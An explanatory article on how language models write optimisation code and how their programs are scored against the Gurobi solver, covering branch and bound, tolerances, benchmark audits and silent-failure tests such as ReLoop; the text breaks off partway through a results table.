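# Language models that write operations-research solver code, and how their programs are evaluated against commercial solvers such as Gurobi

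## What Gurobi does and what a language model is asked to write

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under limits, such as deciding which truck serves which customer, which nurse works which night, or which job goes on which machine first. Companies often hand such problems to a solver, a general-purpose program that takes a mathematical description of the problem and searches for the best solution. Gurobi, a commercial solver from the American company Gurobi Optimization, is one of the strongest. In Gurobi's *The 2025 State of Mathematical Optimization Year-End Recap*, 56% of the users surveyed named planning among their uses and 45% named logistics.

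Large language models can now write the programs that this kind of planning needs. Some of these programs pass a mathematical description of the problem to a solver, while others use their own search algorithm and call no solver. Researchers compare both kinds with Gurobi, and some report that a program matched or beat it. This may mean that the program found a better solution than Gurobi had after an hour, found the same solution sooner, or solved an easier problem than the one posed. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what a solver does and what it reports.

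### A mixed-integer program small enough to solve by hand

Gurobi mainly solves mixed-integer programs (MIPs), which are optimisation problems with an objective and constraints, usually linear, in which some variables must take whole-number values. Whole numbers are needed because many decisions cannot be made in fractions. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* gives the example of a variable that is 1 if a company builds a warehouse and 0 if it does not.

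Take three items with values 10, 13 and 7 and weights 4, 6 and 3, and a bag that holds a weight of 9. Let x₁ be 1 if item 1 goes into the bag and 0 if it stays out, and likewise for x₂ and x₃. The problem is then:

maximise 10x₁ + 13x₂ + 7x₃
subject to 4x₁ + 6x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 9, with each x equal to 0 or 1.

The formulation is the choice of variables, constraint and objective, and an instance is the problem with particular numbers filled in. This instance has only eight ways to pack, so anyone can try them all. With fifty items there are more than a thousand trillion, and a solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

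It does so by first solving an easier problem, the linear relaxation, which lets the bag hold fractions of items. The best fractional packing takes the items in order of value per unit of weight: all of item 1, all of item 3, then a third of item 2, for a value of 10 + 7 + 4.33 = 21.33. Every whole-item packing is also a valid fractional packing, so 21.33 is an upper bound on the value of any whole-item packing.

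The solver also needs a feasible solution it can return. Dropping the third of item 2 leaves items 1 and 3, worth 17, and Gurobi runs many rounding heuristics roughly like this. The best feasible solution found so far is called the incumbent. Here it is worth 17, and no solution can be worth more than 21.33. The MIP gap is the difference between these two numbers divided by the incumbent's value, here (21.33 − 17) / 17 = 25.5%.

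To close the gap, the solver branches. It picks a variable with a fractional value, here x₂, and splits the problem into one version with item 2 excluded and one with it included. It then solves the relaxation of each and repeats the split where necessary. The whole search fits in a table.

| Restriction added | Best fractional packing | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | items 1 and 3, a third of item 2 | 21.33 | branch on item 2 |
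| item 2 out | items 1 and 3 | 17 | already whole, stop here |
| item 2 in | item 2, three quarters of item 1 | 20.5 | branch on item 1 |
| item 2 in, item 1 out | items 2 and 3 | 20 | new incumbent |
| items 2 and 1 in | none, they weigh 10 | none | infeasible, stop here |

This method is called branch and bound. After the split on item 2, the incumbent is still 17, but the bound has dropped from 21.33 to 20.5 and the MIP gap from 25.5% to 20.6%. Much of a solver's work consists of tightening the bound like this without improving the incumbent. At the end of the table, the incumbent and the bound are both 20, so the gap is zero and 20 is proved optimal.

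A modern solver can shorten the search by adding constraints. Items 1 and 2 together weigh 10, so no legal packing contains both, and the solver may add the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Every whole-item packing that fits the bag satisfies it, but the fractional packing worth 21.33 does not. Solving the relaxation again with this constraint gives items 2 and 3, worth 20, without branching. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, and Gurobi's primer describes cutting planes as the biggest single contributor to the field's recent progress. This is also why two correct formulations of one problem can take very different amounts of time to solve. If the modeller had included x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 from the start, the search would have been unnecessary.

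### Scoring a program that returns 17, 20 or 23

To compare a language model's program for the bag problem with Gurobi, an evaluator needs a reference run and a checker. The reference run is the Gurobi run, including its formulation, time limit, hardware and settings. The checker is separate code that tests the returned solution against every constraint and recomputes its objective value.

If the program returns items 1 and 3, the checker finds a weight of 7 and a value of 17. The solution is feasible, and its gap to the reference is (20 − 17) / 20 = 15%. Papers tend to call both this and the MIP gap "the gap", but the gap to the reference compares the program's solution with the solver's, while the MIP gap compares the solver's incumbent with its own bound. When Gurobi's search began, the same packing had a MIP gap of 25.5%, although it was 15% short of the optimum.

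If the program returns items 1 and 2, the value is 23, but the items weigh 10 and the bag holds only 9. A scorer that compared only objective values would rank the program 15% better than Gurobi. Any value clearly better than a proved optimum signals an error, most often in the returned solution, though the reference formulation may also contain a constraint that the original problem does not.

Beating the solver's objective value is weaker evidence of an error when the reference run stopped early. Suppose Gurobi ran out of time on a maximization problem with an incumbent of 17 and a bound of 21.33. A program that then returns 20 has legitimately beaten the reference run by 17.6%, but a result of 23 must be wrong because it exceeds the bound. Any valid improvement must lie above the incumbent and no higher than the bound. When the solver has finished an instance, the two values coincide,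 so a program can improve only on the solver's running time.

Gurobi's runtime can mean either the time it takes to find the best solution or the time it takes to prove that no better one exists. In the table above, the solver can find the packing worth 20 before it has ruled out the last branch. A heuristic looks for good solutions without proving that they are optimal, so its runtime is comparable only to the first of these times. Both times vary with solver settings, chance differences between runs, and the version of the solver. Gurobi's *What's New* reports that version 14.0 is 26% faster on MIPs than version 13.0, on average over the company's internal library of models.

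### Tolerances, time limits and MIPLIB

Computers round most fractions, so a solver cannot require constraints to hold exactly. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default allowances: a solution may violate a constraint by up to 0.000001, and a whole-number variable may be up to 0.00001 away from a whole number. In the bag problem, a weight of 9.0000005 would therefore pass. The allowances are absolute, so the choice of units matters. An excess of one gram is allowed when weights are in tonnes, but only a millionth of a gram when they are in grams. The effect is worst for big-M constraints, which multiply a yes-or-no variable by a very large coefficient.

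A solution that violates a constraint slightly, within the solver's tolerance, therefore still counts as feasible. Gurobi may accept such a solution but does not search for one. A checker also needs a tolerance, and it has to be compatible with the solver's. A stricter checker can reject the reference solution, while a much looser one can let a generated program improve its objective value a little by slightly violating every constraint at once.

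Gurobi returns a status code at the end of a run. According to Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, OPTIMAL means solved to optimality "subject to tolerances", INFEASIBLE means that the solver has proved that no solution exists, and TIME_LIMIT means only that the run reached its time limit. A run can end as optimal with a small gap remaining. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains that the search stops once the MIP gap falls below the MIPGap parameter, which the user can change. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that the company cannot provide a mathematical proof that a returned MIP solution is truly optimal, because the arithmetic has finite precision and some models badly magnify rounding errors. This hardly matters for most business problems, but it is a reason to treat a result that beats the reported optimum in the seventh digit as noise and one that beats it by 15% as a bug.

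The forum thread *Gurobi reports UNKNOWN_RESULT_STATUS when Solution count = 10* shows what Gurobi can return when it runs out of time. A user of JuMP, a modelling package for the programming language Julia, posted the output of a minimisation problem. Gurobi had reached its 120-second time limit with ten feasible solutions. The best had an objective value of 3,542,150 and the lower bound was 3,535,800, which left a MIP gap of 0.179%. That solution might be optimal. If it isn't, a generated program could improve on it by at most 0.179%.

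Developers benchmark their solvers on MIPLIB, the Mixed Integer Programming Library, a public collection of problem instances started in 1992. The current edition, MIPLIB 2017, has 1,065 instances from industry and research, 240 of which form a benchmark set. Each instance is a file of variables, coefficients and limits, so somebody has already chosen the formulation. The library labels each instance easy, hard or open. An instance is open if nobody has yet proved an optimum. For open instances, the library lists the best known solution, which it may still be possible to improve.

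### Answering without a solver

The most direct request to a language model is for the plan itself, such as which items to put in the bag. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used 200 problems in plain English, twenty from each of ten fields such as vehicle routing, shift scheduling and portfolio selection. The models had no solver, got no feedback, and had to return a finished plan in a fixed format. The researchers kept only problems that Gurobi had solved to a proved optimum within the time limit, so the best a model could do was match Gurobi's result.

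A checker then tested each plan against every constraint and marked it infeasible if it violated any of them. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, returned feasible plans for 65.0% of the problems and plans within 0.1% of Gurobi's value for 30.5%. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview were 44.5% and 8.5%. Feasible plans averaged between 89% and 96% of the optimal value, depending on the model. Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility, more than solution quality, is the main bottleneck.

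Their counts support this, though less strongly than the headline suggests. Of 1,200 answers from the six models, 647 were feasible and 205 came within 0.1% of Gurobi. The other 553 answers violated a constraint or weren't returned in readable form, and 442 were feasible but missed the 0.1% threshold. With a 5% threshold, only 190 feasible answers fall short. Whether feasibility is the main obstacle therefore depends a good deal on how close to Gurobi's result the user needs to be.

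Results also depend on the problem. When the models chose which warehouses to open, 102 of 120 plans were feasible, but none was within 0.1% of the optimum, and the median plan was 9.4% off. The models seem to have opened cheap sites and assigned nearby customers to them, which is sensible but costs more than the best plan. They did far better at deciding how much of each product to make, where 68 of 100 feasible plans were within 0.1% of the optimum. On crew assignment, they produced one feasible plan in 120 attempts.

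In project planning, nearly all failures were tasks with too few periods, and they occurred across all six models and almost all problems. Tso and colleagues attribute this to the models misunderstanding the problem. But an ambiguity in how the prompts define a task's start and finish would explain it just as well, since models from three companies made the same mistake.

The experiment also supports using the checker, because an evaluation that trusted the models' own figures would have recorded wins they had not achieved. Each model stated the objective value of its own plan and got it wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. GPT-5.2-pro once found a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. Gemini gave some investment returns as percentages where the format required decimals.

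Tso and colleagues suggest that a firm might want direct answers when no solver is available, when it needs an answer quickly, or when a rough plan can serve as a solver's starting point. They do not recommend direct answers for production use. The speed argument is hard to reconcile with their own set-up, in which most of the models could spend up to 55,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, at a cost of $0.50 to $3.00 per problem.

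### Writing a formulation

A language model can instead write the formulation and leave the search to Gurobi. It reads a description of the problem and produces code, typically Python, that declares the variables, constraints and objective. For the warehouse problem, the code declares a yes-or-no variable for each site and a variable for the share of each customer's demand that each site serves. The constraints keep closed sites from serving anyone, enforce capacities and cover conditions such as "if site A opens, site B must open too". The solver then has to satisfy all the constraints at once, which the models in ConstraintBench did badly. Tso and colleagues call this route more reliable for most applications.

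The language model can translate the problem incorrectly. If it omits the bag's weight limit, Gurobi packs all three items and reports 30, with the status OPTIMAL. If it declares the variables as whole numbers without capping them at 1, Gurobi packs three copies of item 3 and reports 21, again with the status OPTIMAL. Both times, the status is correct for the problem in the code, but that is not the problem the user wanted to solve. Anyone who knows that the true optimum is 20 would spot the mistake immediately, but a firm with a new problem doesn't know the optimum in advance.

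Gurobi's *Testing*, the company's advice to people who use language models this way, suggests asking whether the objective value is plausible, having the model write code that checks feasibility, and entering a known feasible plan, such as the one the firm follows today, to see whether the formulation allows it and gives the right cost. The known plan is probably the most useful check because it comes from outside the conversation, whereas a model that misread the problem can easily repeat the mistake in its feasibility checker. In its own tests, Gurobi found that a faulty formulation usually came from a basic misinterpretation of the prompt, which small corrections could not fix.

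Firms want language models that can write formulations because few people can do the job. The number of people able to use optimisation lags well behind what the method can do, according to an Efficiently Connected article quoted in Gurobi's newsroom. In a survey of commercial users published by Gurobi (2025), only 6% combined optimisation with generative AI. A follow-up survey, which Gurobi (2026) announced in October, found that use was rising. Gurobi now sells into this market itself. According to its Intelligence Hub manual (Gurobi, 2026), its assistant Modeler, on general release since October 2026, works out a specification with the user, writes the code and a set of tests, runs them, and stops if the specification, code and tests contradict each other. The manual tells users to verify any output before relying on it.

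### Writing an algorithm

The remaining option is to have the language model write the search method itself, so that the generated program takes in an instance and returns a solution without calling a solver. This is attractive for problems too large for a solver to handle in the time available. Experts have long written special-purpose heuristics for such problems, and the survey *Advances in LLM-Assisted Combinatorial Optimization* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the dependence on expert-designed solvers and manual tuning as the reason for bringing in language models. A firm that plans the same kind of route every morning might also prefer a slightly worse plan within seconds to a provably optimal one at noon.

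An algorithm of this kind usually comes without a bound. It returns a packing worth 17 but no evidence of whether 20 is possible, so evaluators can judge its quality only by comparing it with something else. One comparison is not enough, because the ranking of two programs can change from one instance to another. For the bag problem, one simple program packs items in order of value per unit of weight, skipping whatever no longer fits. It chooses items 1 and 3, worth 17. Another packs the most valuable item first, then whatever still fits. It chooses items 2 and 3, worth 20, which ties with Gurobi. If the bag's capacity drops from 9 to 7, the first program still gets 17, which is now the optimum, while the second gets 13.

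## Modelling benchmarks that check the optimal value: NL4Opt to MIPLIB-NL

A program that passes a formulation to a solver is easier to grade than one with its own search algorithm. The solver can prove its result optimal, so a small problem has one correct objective value. An evaluator can store that value in advance and compare it with what the program prints.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OptiBench Meets ReSocratic*, give a typical problem. A county with six cities wants to build as few fire stations as possible, but every city must have one within a 15-minute drive. The problem text includes a table of driving times. A language model writes a Python program with a yes-or-no variable for building a station in each city, a constraint that each city has a station within 15 minutes, and the number of stations as the objective to minimize. The optimal value is 2, because stations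 in cities 2 and 4 cover every city and no single station does. The evaluator runs the program, which calls a solver, and the program passes if it prints 2. A model's accuracy is the share of problems on which its program passes, usually with one attempt per problem.

The organisers of NL4Opt, the competition that started this line of work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, turned each formulation into tables of coefficients and compared these with a reference instead of checking the optimal value. A problem has many correct formulations, and one that used different variables from the reference could fail the comparison. According to Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, Chain-of-Experts, a 2024 system in which several language models divide the work, introduced the method of running the program and checking its value. Later evaluations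 adopted this method.

### Five collections of word problems

NL4Opt has 289 elementary test problems. Xiao and colleagues found that the formulations of these problems contain between five and six variables and constraints on average. MAMO, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has 652 easy problems and 211 complex ones. IndustryOR has 100 problems from various industries. Even in IndustryOR and the complex part of MAMO, the average formulation has only 13 or 14 variables and constraints.

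OptiBench, the source of the fire-station problem, has 605 problems from textbooks and university coursework. Some are nonlinear, such as finding the largest open box one can fold from a sheet of cardboard. Some papers call this benchmark ReSocratic to distinguish it from another OptiBench, which has 816 problems. OptMATH has 166 test problems with longer descriptions, and it also includes nonlinear problems as well as MIPs. Researchers at Peking University produced each test problem by starting with a mathematical model and having a language model write a story to fit it.

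Scores on these benchmarks have risen considerably. *OR-Toolformer* (Zhang, Zhou and Liu, 2025) included older models for comparison. Of these, GPT-4 passed 47.3% of NL4Opt and 28.0% of IndustryOR, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best result on MAMO's complex problems, at 48.3%. About a year later, *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems. SIRL, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for this task with solver feedback, passed 98.9% of MAMO's easy problems, 87.4% of its complex ones and 87.9% of NL4Opt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on scored highest on IndustryOR (76.2%) and OptMATH (47.6%).

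Better models account for only part of the rise. The test sets also changed, because many of the stored answers turned out to be wrong.

### Errors in the stored answers

Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for faults in seven collections, and at least three experts confirmed each fault. Some problem statements left the objective unbounded, some defined parameters too poorly for any solver to solve the problem, and some problems had the wrong stored answer. *OptiMind*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), reports a second audit. Operations-research faculty and doctoral students reviewed three of the harder collections four times over a month and counted every problem that needed correction or clarification.

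| Collection | Problems | Faulty, Xiao and colleagues | Faulty, Zhang and colleagues | Best score, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | at least 26.4% | not audited | 87.9% |
| MAMO, easy | 652 | at least 8.1% | not audited | 98.9% |
| MAMO, complex | 211 | at least 23.7% | 51% | 87.4% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | at least 54.0% | 50% | 76.2% |
| OptiBench | 605 | at least 16.0% | not audited | 93.1% |
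| OptMATH | 166 | not audited | 41% (linear problems only) | 47.6% |

The audits agree on IndustryOR and differ by a factor of two on MAMO's complex problems. The Microsoft team's broader definition probably explains much of that difference, since an ambiguous problem can still have a defensible answer.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored between 40% and 60% on the original releases of the collections and between 70% and 90% on the corrected ones, with the same prompting. Much of what had looked like an inability to model was therefore due to faults in the benchmarks. The increase cannot all be attributed to correct programs that had been marked wrong, because the reviewers also clarified unclear problems, which made them easier.

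OptMATH is probably the clearest case. Claude's 47.6% corresponds to 79 of all 166 problems, so Li and colleagues seem to have used the uncorrected set. On the corrected linear problems, the Microsoft team reports 91.0% for its own 20-billion-parameter model, which had expert hints and five rounds of solver feedback. GPT-5 scored between 88% and 90% with the same number of rounds and no hints. The extra rounds and the exclusion of nonlinear problems must account for some of the difference from Claude's score. But with 41% of the linear problems faulty, even an excellent modeller might not have scored much above 60% on the original set.

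Models trained on similar data evidently learn some of the same mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the original training problems, its average accuracy on the corrected tests was 57.9%, compared with 68.2% without fine-tuning. The same procedure with cleaned data gave 81.7%.

Several groups have since made their own corrections, so the same benchmark name can now refer to different sets of problems. NL4Opt originally had 289 problems, but the version in *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), the paper that introduced SIRL, has 245, and the version in *OptiSkill* (2026) has 213. *Solver-Informed RL*, which describes the errors in these datasets as minor, still uses 100 IndustryOR problems, while *OptiSkill* keeps only the 42 validated ones. Li and colleagues' percentages for IndustryOR are also consistent with 42 problems, in which case Claude's 76.2% would mean that 32 programs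 passed, and one more or one fewer would change the score by more than two points.

The smaller set does allow one fairly clean comparison over time. In Xiao and colleagues' tests after cleaning, a 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 16 of the 42 IndustryOR problems (38.1%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed twice as many. That is real progress, but the set may have become easier, since long and complicated problems are the most likely to contain a fault and be removed.

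### The right value from the wrong program

Even if every stored answer is correct, an incorrect program can match one by accident. In the earlier bag problem, the items have values of 10, 13 and 7 and weights of 4, 6 and 3, and the capacity is 9. Suppose a new rule says that items 1 and 3 cannot both be packed. The best packing is still items 2 and 3, worth 20, so a program that omits the rule returns the same packing and value, and passes.

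The omission can produce a wrong answer on other data. At a capacity of 7, the faulty program packs items 1 and 3 and reports 17, but that packing is no longer feasible, and the best feasible one is item 2 alone, worth 13. A firm would run such a program on new orders every morning, so a match on the stored instance gives it little protection. Later tests designed to expose omitted constraints also work by changing the data.

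The benchmarks contain problems with this weakness. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a company extracts metal by two processes. Each run of process J yields 5 units of metal, uses 8 units of water and causes 3 units of pollution. Each run of process P yields 9 units of metal, uses 6 of water and causes 5 of pollution. The company may use at most 1,500 units of water and cause at most 1,350 units of pollution. The best plan is to run process P 250 times, for 2,250 units of metal. This uses all the water but causes only 1,250 units of pollution, so the pollution limit has no effect and a program that omits it still gets full marks.

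Yang and colleagues check the values of the variables as well as the objective, which is a stricter test than most. It would catch some errors that comparing objective values alone misses. If a program for the fire-station problem allowed a 20-minute drive instead of 15, the minimum would still be two stations, but the solver might put them in cities 3 and 6, too far from city 1. The extra check would not catch the error in the metal problem, because the faulty program finds the same plan. It can also mark a correct program wrong when a problem has several optimal plans and the benchmark stores only one.

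Zhang and colleagues drew 30 of their model's passing programs at random from the three corrected collections, and their experts found all 30 formulations correct. This is the best evidence in favour of value matching, but it is limited. The result is still compatible with roughly one in ten passing programs being faulty, and the sample comes from one model on small problems. Textbook exercises also tend to include constraints that affect the answer, although the metal problem is an exception, whereas a real planning problem may have many rules that matter only on unusual days.

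### Correct programs that fail

The opposite error, rejecting a program that reasonably translates the text, is easier to produce. If the water limit in the metal problem rises from 1,500 to 1,505, the optimum is 2,257.5 units of metal when a process can stop partway and 2,250 when the company can only run whole batches. The problem's wording, "how many" of each process to perform, allows either reading. A program based on one reading fails if the stored answer is based on the other.

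*Solver-Informed RL* ignores errors in variable type, and *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) counts a program as correct if its formulation gives the stored value with either whole-number or continuous variables. Such rules also accept programs with real mistakes. In the original bag problem, a program that packs a third of item 2 would count as correct under the second rule, because its formulation gives 20 when the variables must be whole numbers.

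The numerical tolerance has a similar trade-off. OptMATH's rule, which the Microsoft team also uses, compares the program's value ẑ with the stored value z* and requires

|ẑ − z*| / (|z*| + 1) < 0.000001.

The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when the optimum is zero. For a stored value of 20, the program may be off by about 0.00002. With a tolerance this strict, ordinary rounding of the stored value can make every correct program fail. For example, if the bag could hold fractions of items, the optimum would be 21.3333..., and a correct program would fail if the stored value were 21.33. OPT-Engine, a benchmark from 2026, uses a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which would allow for the rounding. On a plan that costs ten million dollars, it would also accept an error of almost ten thousand dollars, enough to hide a small omitted cost.

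Solvers also add some imprecision. Gurobi's default limit for the MIP gap is 0.01%, a hundred times looser than OptMATH's rule. The search normally closes the gap completely on textbook problems. On large instances, a correct formulation may return a value that is within Gurobi's limit but outside the evaluator's tolerance.

Other disputes concern what the problem allows. Zhang and colleagues discuss a MAMO problem in which some regions have more medicine than they need and others too little, with a transport cost for each pair of regions. GPT-OSS-20B allowed shipments only from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. It failed because sending medicine through a third region was sometimes cheaper. The team's hint to models for such problems is to allow intermediate stops unless the text rules them out. This is sound advice for minimising cost, but it is partly a convention, and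 a model that learns it becomes better at matching the interpretation behind the stored answer.

### OPT-Engine and problems of adjustable size

The older collections also have a fixed size. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OptMATH's network problems typically have about five nodes. Models may well have seen some of the published problems in training. OPT-Engine therefore generates new problems on demand, covering ten standard types. Five are linear programs, which need no whole-number variables: inventory, portfolio, production, transport and pollution control. The others are the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), knapsack, bin packing, job-shop scheduling and minimum-cost network flow.

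The user picks a problem type and a size, such as the number of cities. A generator draws the numbers, and a solver program written in advance for that type computes the optimum. If the numbers allow no feasible solution, the generator draws again. A template then turns the numbers into a plain problem statement, which a language model retells as a business story. Another language model and a set of fixed rules compare the story with the original, and if they find a discrepancy, the first model starts the story over. Because the optimum comes from the same numbers as the text, the stored answers should be largely free of the errors in the hand-made collections.

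Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on ten new instances of each problem type and size. As the problems grew, the models' accuracy stayed high or fell slightly when they wrote solver code, but fell steeply when they reasoned in text alone. Access to computational tools fixed some of the arithmetic, but the answers still broke constraints on the whole plan. This agrees with ConstraintBench, where models without a solver often returned infeasible plans.

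The steady performance of solver code as problems grow is limited evidence of modelling ability, because a formulation for a tour of 50 cities has the same kinds of variables and constraints as one for five, only more of them. A language model that can write the standard formulation just has to copy a longer table of distances correctly, and the solver finds the tour. Chen and colleagues also varied the wording, the objective and the constraints separately, which tests modelling more directly. They conclude that language models have more trouble formulating the constraints than understanding the text or handling a new objective.

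Some failures come from broken code rather than from modelling. On the travelling salesman problem, 83.1% of GPT-5.1's programs ran without crashing, compared with 23.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model. At small problem sizes, the Qwen model did better by reasoning in text than by writing code, because so much of its code was broken. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its knapsack programs that ran from 23.1% to 99.6%, but the share for the travelling salesman problem reached only 38.1%.

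### MIPLIB-NL

Li and colleagues built the MIPLIB-NL benchmark from 223 instances of MIPLIB 2017. Most of these instances have proved optima, but they lack a problem description, and their files often contain thousands of unexplained rows.

Operations-research experts start the reconstruction by working out which rows belong together. In the instance wachplan, a roster for guards, a single rule limits how many shifts a guard may work in any stretch of consecutive time slots. In the file, this rule becomes a separate row for every guard and every starting slot. The roster is cyclic, so a stretch that begins near the end continues at the start. The experts use variable names, repeated coefficients and any papers about the instance to replace thousands of rows with a few rules of the form "for every guard and every slot".

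Occasionally this requires investigation. The instance sorrell3 has 1,024 yes-or-no variables and many constraints that each prevent two variables from both being 1. An expert worked on it with a language model, which identified 1,024 as the number of ten-digit binary strings and tested for symmetries that the expert proposed. The expert eventually guessed that two variables cannot both be 1 if their strings share a common subsequence of at least eight digits, and a script confirmed this.

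Once the experts know the rules, they write a description that covers every group of variables and constraints. A language model may polish the wording but must not add constraints, invent coefficients or change references to the data. The numbers go into separate files, which the generated program must read. This keeps the text short even for huge instances and resembles practice in firms, which store orders and distances in a database.

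To validate a description, Li and colleagues gave several strong language models the description and the data files, but not the original formulation. Each model had up to eight attempts. If any attempt reproduced the solver's result for the original instance, the description counted as sufficient. If all attempts failed, the experts reviewed the instance with a language model's help and corrected any mistakes they found.

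This procedure is more careful than those used for the older collections, but its first check only compares optimal values, so a description that omits a constraint can pass if the constraint does not affect the optimum. The instances that no model solved depend on the experts' review, which Li and colleagues describe as structural rather than exhaustive because the files are so large. Some faulty descriptions may therefore remain, most likely among the instances that models fail. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) leaves out three of the 223 released instances because their data files are empty.

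The scoring also leaves out instances with no known optimum to match. Eight of the 223 have no feasible solution, and 15 are open. That should leave 200, but most of the published percentages fit a total of 210.

Scores fell sharply on MIPLIB-NL, where the 14 systems averaged 17.9%, compared with 78.8% on NL4Opt and 91.8% on MAMO's easy problems. GPT-5.1 did best with 39.1%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 36.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30.0%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do a year later, but the differences between systems are more informative. SIRL beat GPT-5.1 by 25 points on MAMO's complex problems but scored 1.4% on MIPLIB-NL, and the other specially trained models scored between 0% and 5.5%. They had apparently learned to handle short exercises with the numbers in the text, and little of this carried over to problems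 with data files and indexed rules.

Size explains little of the fall in accuracy. The benchmark's instances range from a few dozen variables and constraints to more than a million. Average accuracy was 32.3% on instances with fewer than 500, 22.2% on those with 500 to 999, 24.9% on those with 1,000 to 9,999, and 20.4% on the largest. Even the small instances were therefore far harder than the textbook collections. More likely causes are the structure of the rules, the separate data files and perhaps some remaining faults in the descriptions. The label "industrial-scale" can mislead, because 67 of the 223 instances have fewer than 1,000 variables and constraints, and some are artificial test cases rather than problems from firms.

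Li and colleagues sorted the failures by type. Modelling errors made up 48.3%, including missing capacity constraints, loops that skipped part of the data, and variables linked to the wrong column of a file. Another 45.0% were programs that did not run. These are easier to fix because a crash, unlike a missing constraint, is obvious. The Microsoft team's experiments on smaller problems also show that models correct many of their mistakes when given the solver's output. The remaining 6.7% were runs that reached the time limit. Some of those programs may have contained a correct formulation that was slow to solve, but a test of the final value cannot distinguish that from a wrong formulation.

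## Programs that run but encode the wrong problem: ReLoop and OptiHive

A solver can report the status OPTIMAL even when the formulation omits a rule, and a firm with a new problem has no known answer to check the result against. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where the code runs and the solver returns a feasible solution, but the formulation does not match the problem in the text. For example, an inventory model that ignores shelf life produces a plan that sells expired stock.

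### A 90-point gap in retail planning

Lian and colleagues measured silent failures on RetailOpt-190, their own collection of 190 inventory problems. In the basic version, a retailer plans orders of three perishable products for five distribution centres over 20 periods. Stock ages until it expires, unmet demand costs money, and the premium product can replace the basic one. Other versions change only the numbers or add rules such as delivery delays or minimum orders. Gurobi solved a handwritten formulation of each problem. A program counts as correct if its objective value is within 0.01% of Gurobi's, or within 1% for one group with harder whole-number decisions.

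Of the programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, 173 (91.1%) returned a feasible solution, but only one (0.5%) was correct. This 90-point gap was the largest for any tested model writing programs without further help. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Rounding explains little of DeepSeek's result, since a tolerance of 1% raises its score only to 3.7%. Three models with 32 billion parameters had almost no gap because hardly any of their programs ran.

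With ReLoop's help, Claude solved 95% of the core problems but none of the 20 scarce-resource problems, which keep the same rules and change only numbers, for instance by cutting storage to 30%. Claude's programs may have stated the storage rule wrongly all along, which did no harm while there was plenty of room. But some of the failures may come from the benchmark, because the sample prompt that Lian and colleagues publish differs from their reference formulation. The prompt divides each product's supply among the centres in fixed shares, while the reference lets each centre order separately. Both give the same cost when storage is ample, but the reference can find a cheaper plan when storage is tight, so a program that followed such a prompt exactly would fail. This difference can't account for all 20 failures, because five of those problems have practically unlimited storage.

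### Changing a number and watching the answer

ReLoop tries to prevent silent failures with a longer prompt and to catch the remaining ones with tests. The prompt takes the language model through four steps in a single call. The model first lists the decisions, constraints and data in the problem description. It then writes the mathematical formulation and decides whether each variable can take fractional values (a firm can't order 2.7 pallets, for example). Next it writes Gurobi code that looks up every number by name instead of hard-coding it in a formula. Finally it compares the code with the original description. If the program crashes or the solver finds no feasible solution, the model gets the error report and up to three chances to rewrite the program.

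The tests start once the program runs. In the earlier bag problem, a program that omits the exclusion rule (items 1 and 3 cannot both be packed) returns 17 at capacity 7 instead of 13. A firm that doesn't know the right value wouldn't notice the error, because a drop from 20 to 17 looks reasonable for a smaller bag.

ReLoop's behavioural tests avoid the need for a right answer by checking whether the objective value responds at all. The language model lists the constraints that the text requires, along with the number that governs each. ReLoop changes one of these numbers drastically, for example by dividing a capacity by 1,000 or multiplying a demand by 100, and runs the program again. If the value was z and is now z′, the response is

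r = |z′ − z| / |z|.

When r is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint as probably missing and asks the model for a repair. Between 5% and 30%, it records the result without acting on it. Above 30%, or if the problem becomes infeasible, it treats the constraint as present. It tests costs and revenues in the same way to find terms missing from the objective.

In the bag problem, the rule amounts to "at most 1 of items 1 and 3", so the test divides that 1 by 1,000, which bans both items. At capacity 9, the correct program's best value drops from 20 to 13, a 35% change, and the program passes. The faulty program's value stays at 20, so ReLoop flags it. At capacity 7, ReLoop flags the faulty program again because its value stays at 17, but it also wrongly flags the correct program, whose best packing was already item 2 alone and so doesn't change when the other two items are banned.

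To avoid damaging correct programs, ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the objective value by more than 4%. This safeguard seems to work against the purpose of the tests. At capacity 7, adding the missing rule lowers the faulty program's objective value from 17 to 13, or by 23.5%, so ReLoop would restore the faulty version. The safeguard blocks many bad repairs, but it also blocks good ones whenever the missing rule makes a large difference to the plan.

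### What ReLoop gained

Lian and colleagues tested five models on RetailOpt-190, MAMO's complex problems and a version of IndustryOR that still contained the faults described above. Each cell shows the percentages before and after ReLoop.

| Model | RetailOpt-190, feasible solution | RetailOpt-190, correct | MAMO complex, correct | IndustryOR, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1 → 100.0 | 22.6 → 31.1 | 70.4 → 79.8 | 66.0 → 68.0 |
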